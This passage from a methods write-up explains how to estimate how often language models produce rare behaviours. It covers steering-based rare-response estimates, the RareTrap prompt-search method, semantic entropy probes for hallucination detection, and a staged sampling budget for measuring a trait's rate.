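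The comparison is weakest for the rarest responses. If a request produces a harmful response 1 time in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as the reference contain one on average, and often none. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference samples contained no harmful responses, so the remaining reference rates for the rarest responses are probably too high. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and finding good steering settings requires additional samples.

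They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training, and some rewordings changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the estimate rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful rewording. The 19% is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so it may be somewhat exaggerated, but noise can't explain most of the gap. Ten thousand samples of one wording can therefore miss a trait that a few samples of another would reveal.

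*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RareTrap, which searches for rare behavior by changing the prompt and needs no access to activations or token probabilities. The method starts with up to 1,000 random strings of 40 tokens and keeps the 10% that produced the most extreme responses. It then varies those prompts to build a new set of 1,000 whose responses are all at least as extreme, and repeats until enough responses reach a target. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimated probability.

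The method was tested on responses that run on too long or repeat themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of a response with at least 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,000. That estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long. Across all models, each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 responses.

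Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. Random strings are also unlike real prompts, and drawing them from a different source model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For the open models, they used greedy decoding, so the method measures how rare the triggering prompts are, rather than how often the behavior recurs across repeated runs of the same prompt. Applying the method to deceit or sycophancy would also require a graded score that rises as responses get closer to the trait.

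### Replacing samples with a probe

A probe could avoid repeated sampling altogether by predicting from activations how much the responses would vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried this for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Earlier work had found that a model's answers to a question tend to differ more in meaning when it doesn't know the answer. Semantic entropy measures these differences:

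H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples with meaning k. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a 9 to 1 split gives 0.33 and a 5 to 5 split gives 0.69.

Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples per training question, labeled their entropy high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at a single token. The probes' AUCs were between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of a response, depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

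One check suggests that the probes respond to more than the question's topic. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too. But on one medical dataset, a probe could do well just by recognizing yes/no questions, which have fewer possible answers.

These probes detected hallucinations on new kinds of questions better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100). But they didn't do as well as methods that draw ten samples for every question.

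Semantic entropy groups responses by meaning, but measuring commitment to a trait requires grouping them by whether they show the trait. Ten flattering responses that praise different things about a poem have ten meanings, and so high entropy, even though the model flatters every time. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) makes a similar change for code, grouping programs by what they do instead of how they are written.

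Low entropy also doesn't mean that an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy from five samples had an AUC of only 0.58 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The paper attributes this to models often repeating misconceptions with confidence. Entropy can still be a useful test of commitment, because a model that gives the same false answer every time is committed to it.

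Training a probe still requires samples, because its labels come from them. With ten samples for each of 100 training prompts and 100 test prompts, the researcher needs 2,000 responses before the probe can replace any. If the probe replaced ten samples per new prompt, it would save that many responses after 200 prompts. The behavior probes discussed earlier could replace no more than a few samples, though. At 2.5 samples per prompt, saving 2,000 responses would take 800 prompts. A probe for the rate after every sentence would need about a million continuations for the same 200 prompts, if each prompt has ten responses of 50 sentences and each sentence needs ten continuations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a way to label prompts with fewer samples, using a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that performs as well with 41% fewer samples on average.

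The researcher also has to recheck the probe whenever the model, system prompt or kind of question changes. A check with twenty new prompts and ten samples each takes 200 responses, which would reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

A probe can reduce the number of samples a researcher needs, though she still needs some. Suppose she wants a trait's average rate over 10,000 prompts. She scores every prompt with the probe, samples one response to each of 200 randomly chosen prompts, and subtracts the probe's average error on those 200 from its average score on all 10,000. This removes the probe's overall bias, even if the probe is poor. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with single outcomes and are scaled optimally, the variance of the estimate is about a quarter lower than with the 200 samples alone.

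### A staged procedure

The following plan takes most of its samples on prompts where early results are unclear. The example uses invented numbers: 100 prompts, 1,000 tokens per response, and mixed outcomes on 40 prompts after the first stage.

1. Draw five responses to each prompt, save the activations and judge every response. The average rate should come from this stage alone. If the researcher later adds samples only where outcomes are mixed, a prompt with a true rate of 0.95 gets an average estimate of about 0.98, because a lucky run of five positives never gets corrected.
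2. Draw 15 more responses to each of the 40 mixed prompts, and to ten randomly chosen prompts whose outcomes all agreed. A rate of 0.8 produces five straight positives a third of the time, but 15 more only 4% of the time, so the ten extra prompts show how many of the early agreements were luck.
3. Have the judge rate 100 of the responses four more times, and read some of those on which its verdicts change. If judge noise explains the mixed outcomes, the next stage is unnecessary.
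4. Pick ten responses to undecided prompts, five with the trait and five without. Cut each at eight points and draw 30 continuations from each cut.

| Stage | Responses or continuations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| First samples | 500 | 0.5 million |
| More samples on 50 prompts | 750 | 0.75 million |
| Repeated judging | None (400 extra verdicts) | Almost none |
| Tracing ten responses | 2,400 | About 1.2 million |
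| Total | 3,650 | About 2.5 million |

This takes about 1% of the compute needed to resample after every sentence of 1,000 responses. If the trait never appears but even a rate of 0.1% would matter, the researcher needs about 3,000 responses, all without the trait. She already has up to 1,250 from the first two stages, and most of the rest should come from new prompts and new wordings. A probe is worth training only if she expects to test hundreds more prompts on the same model.
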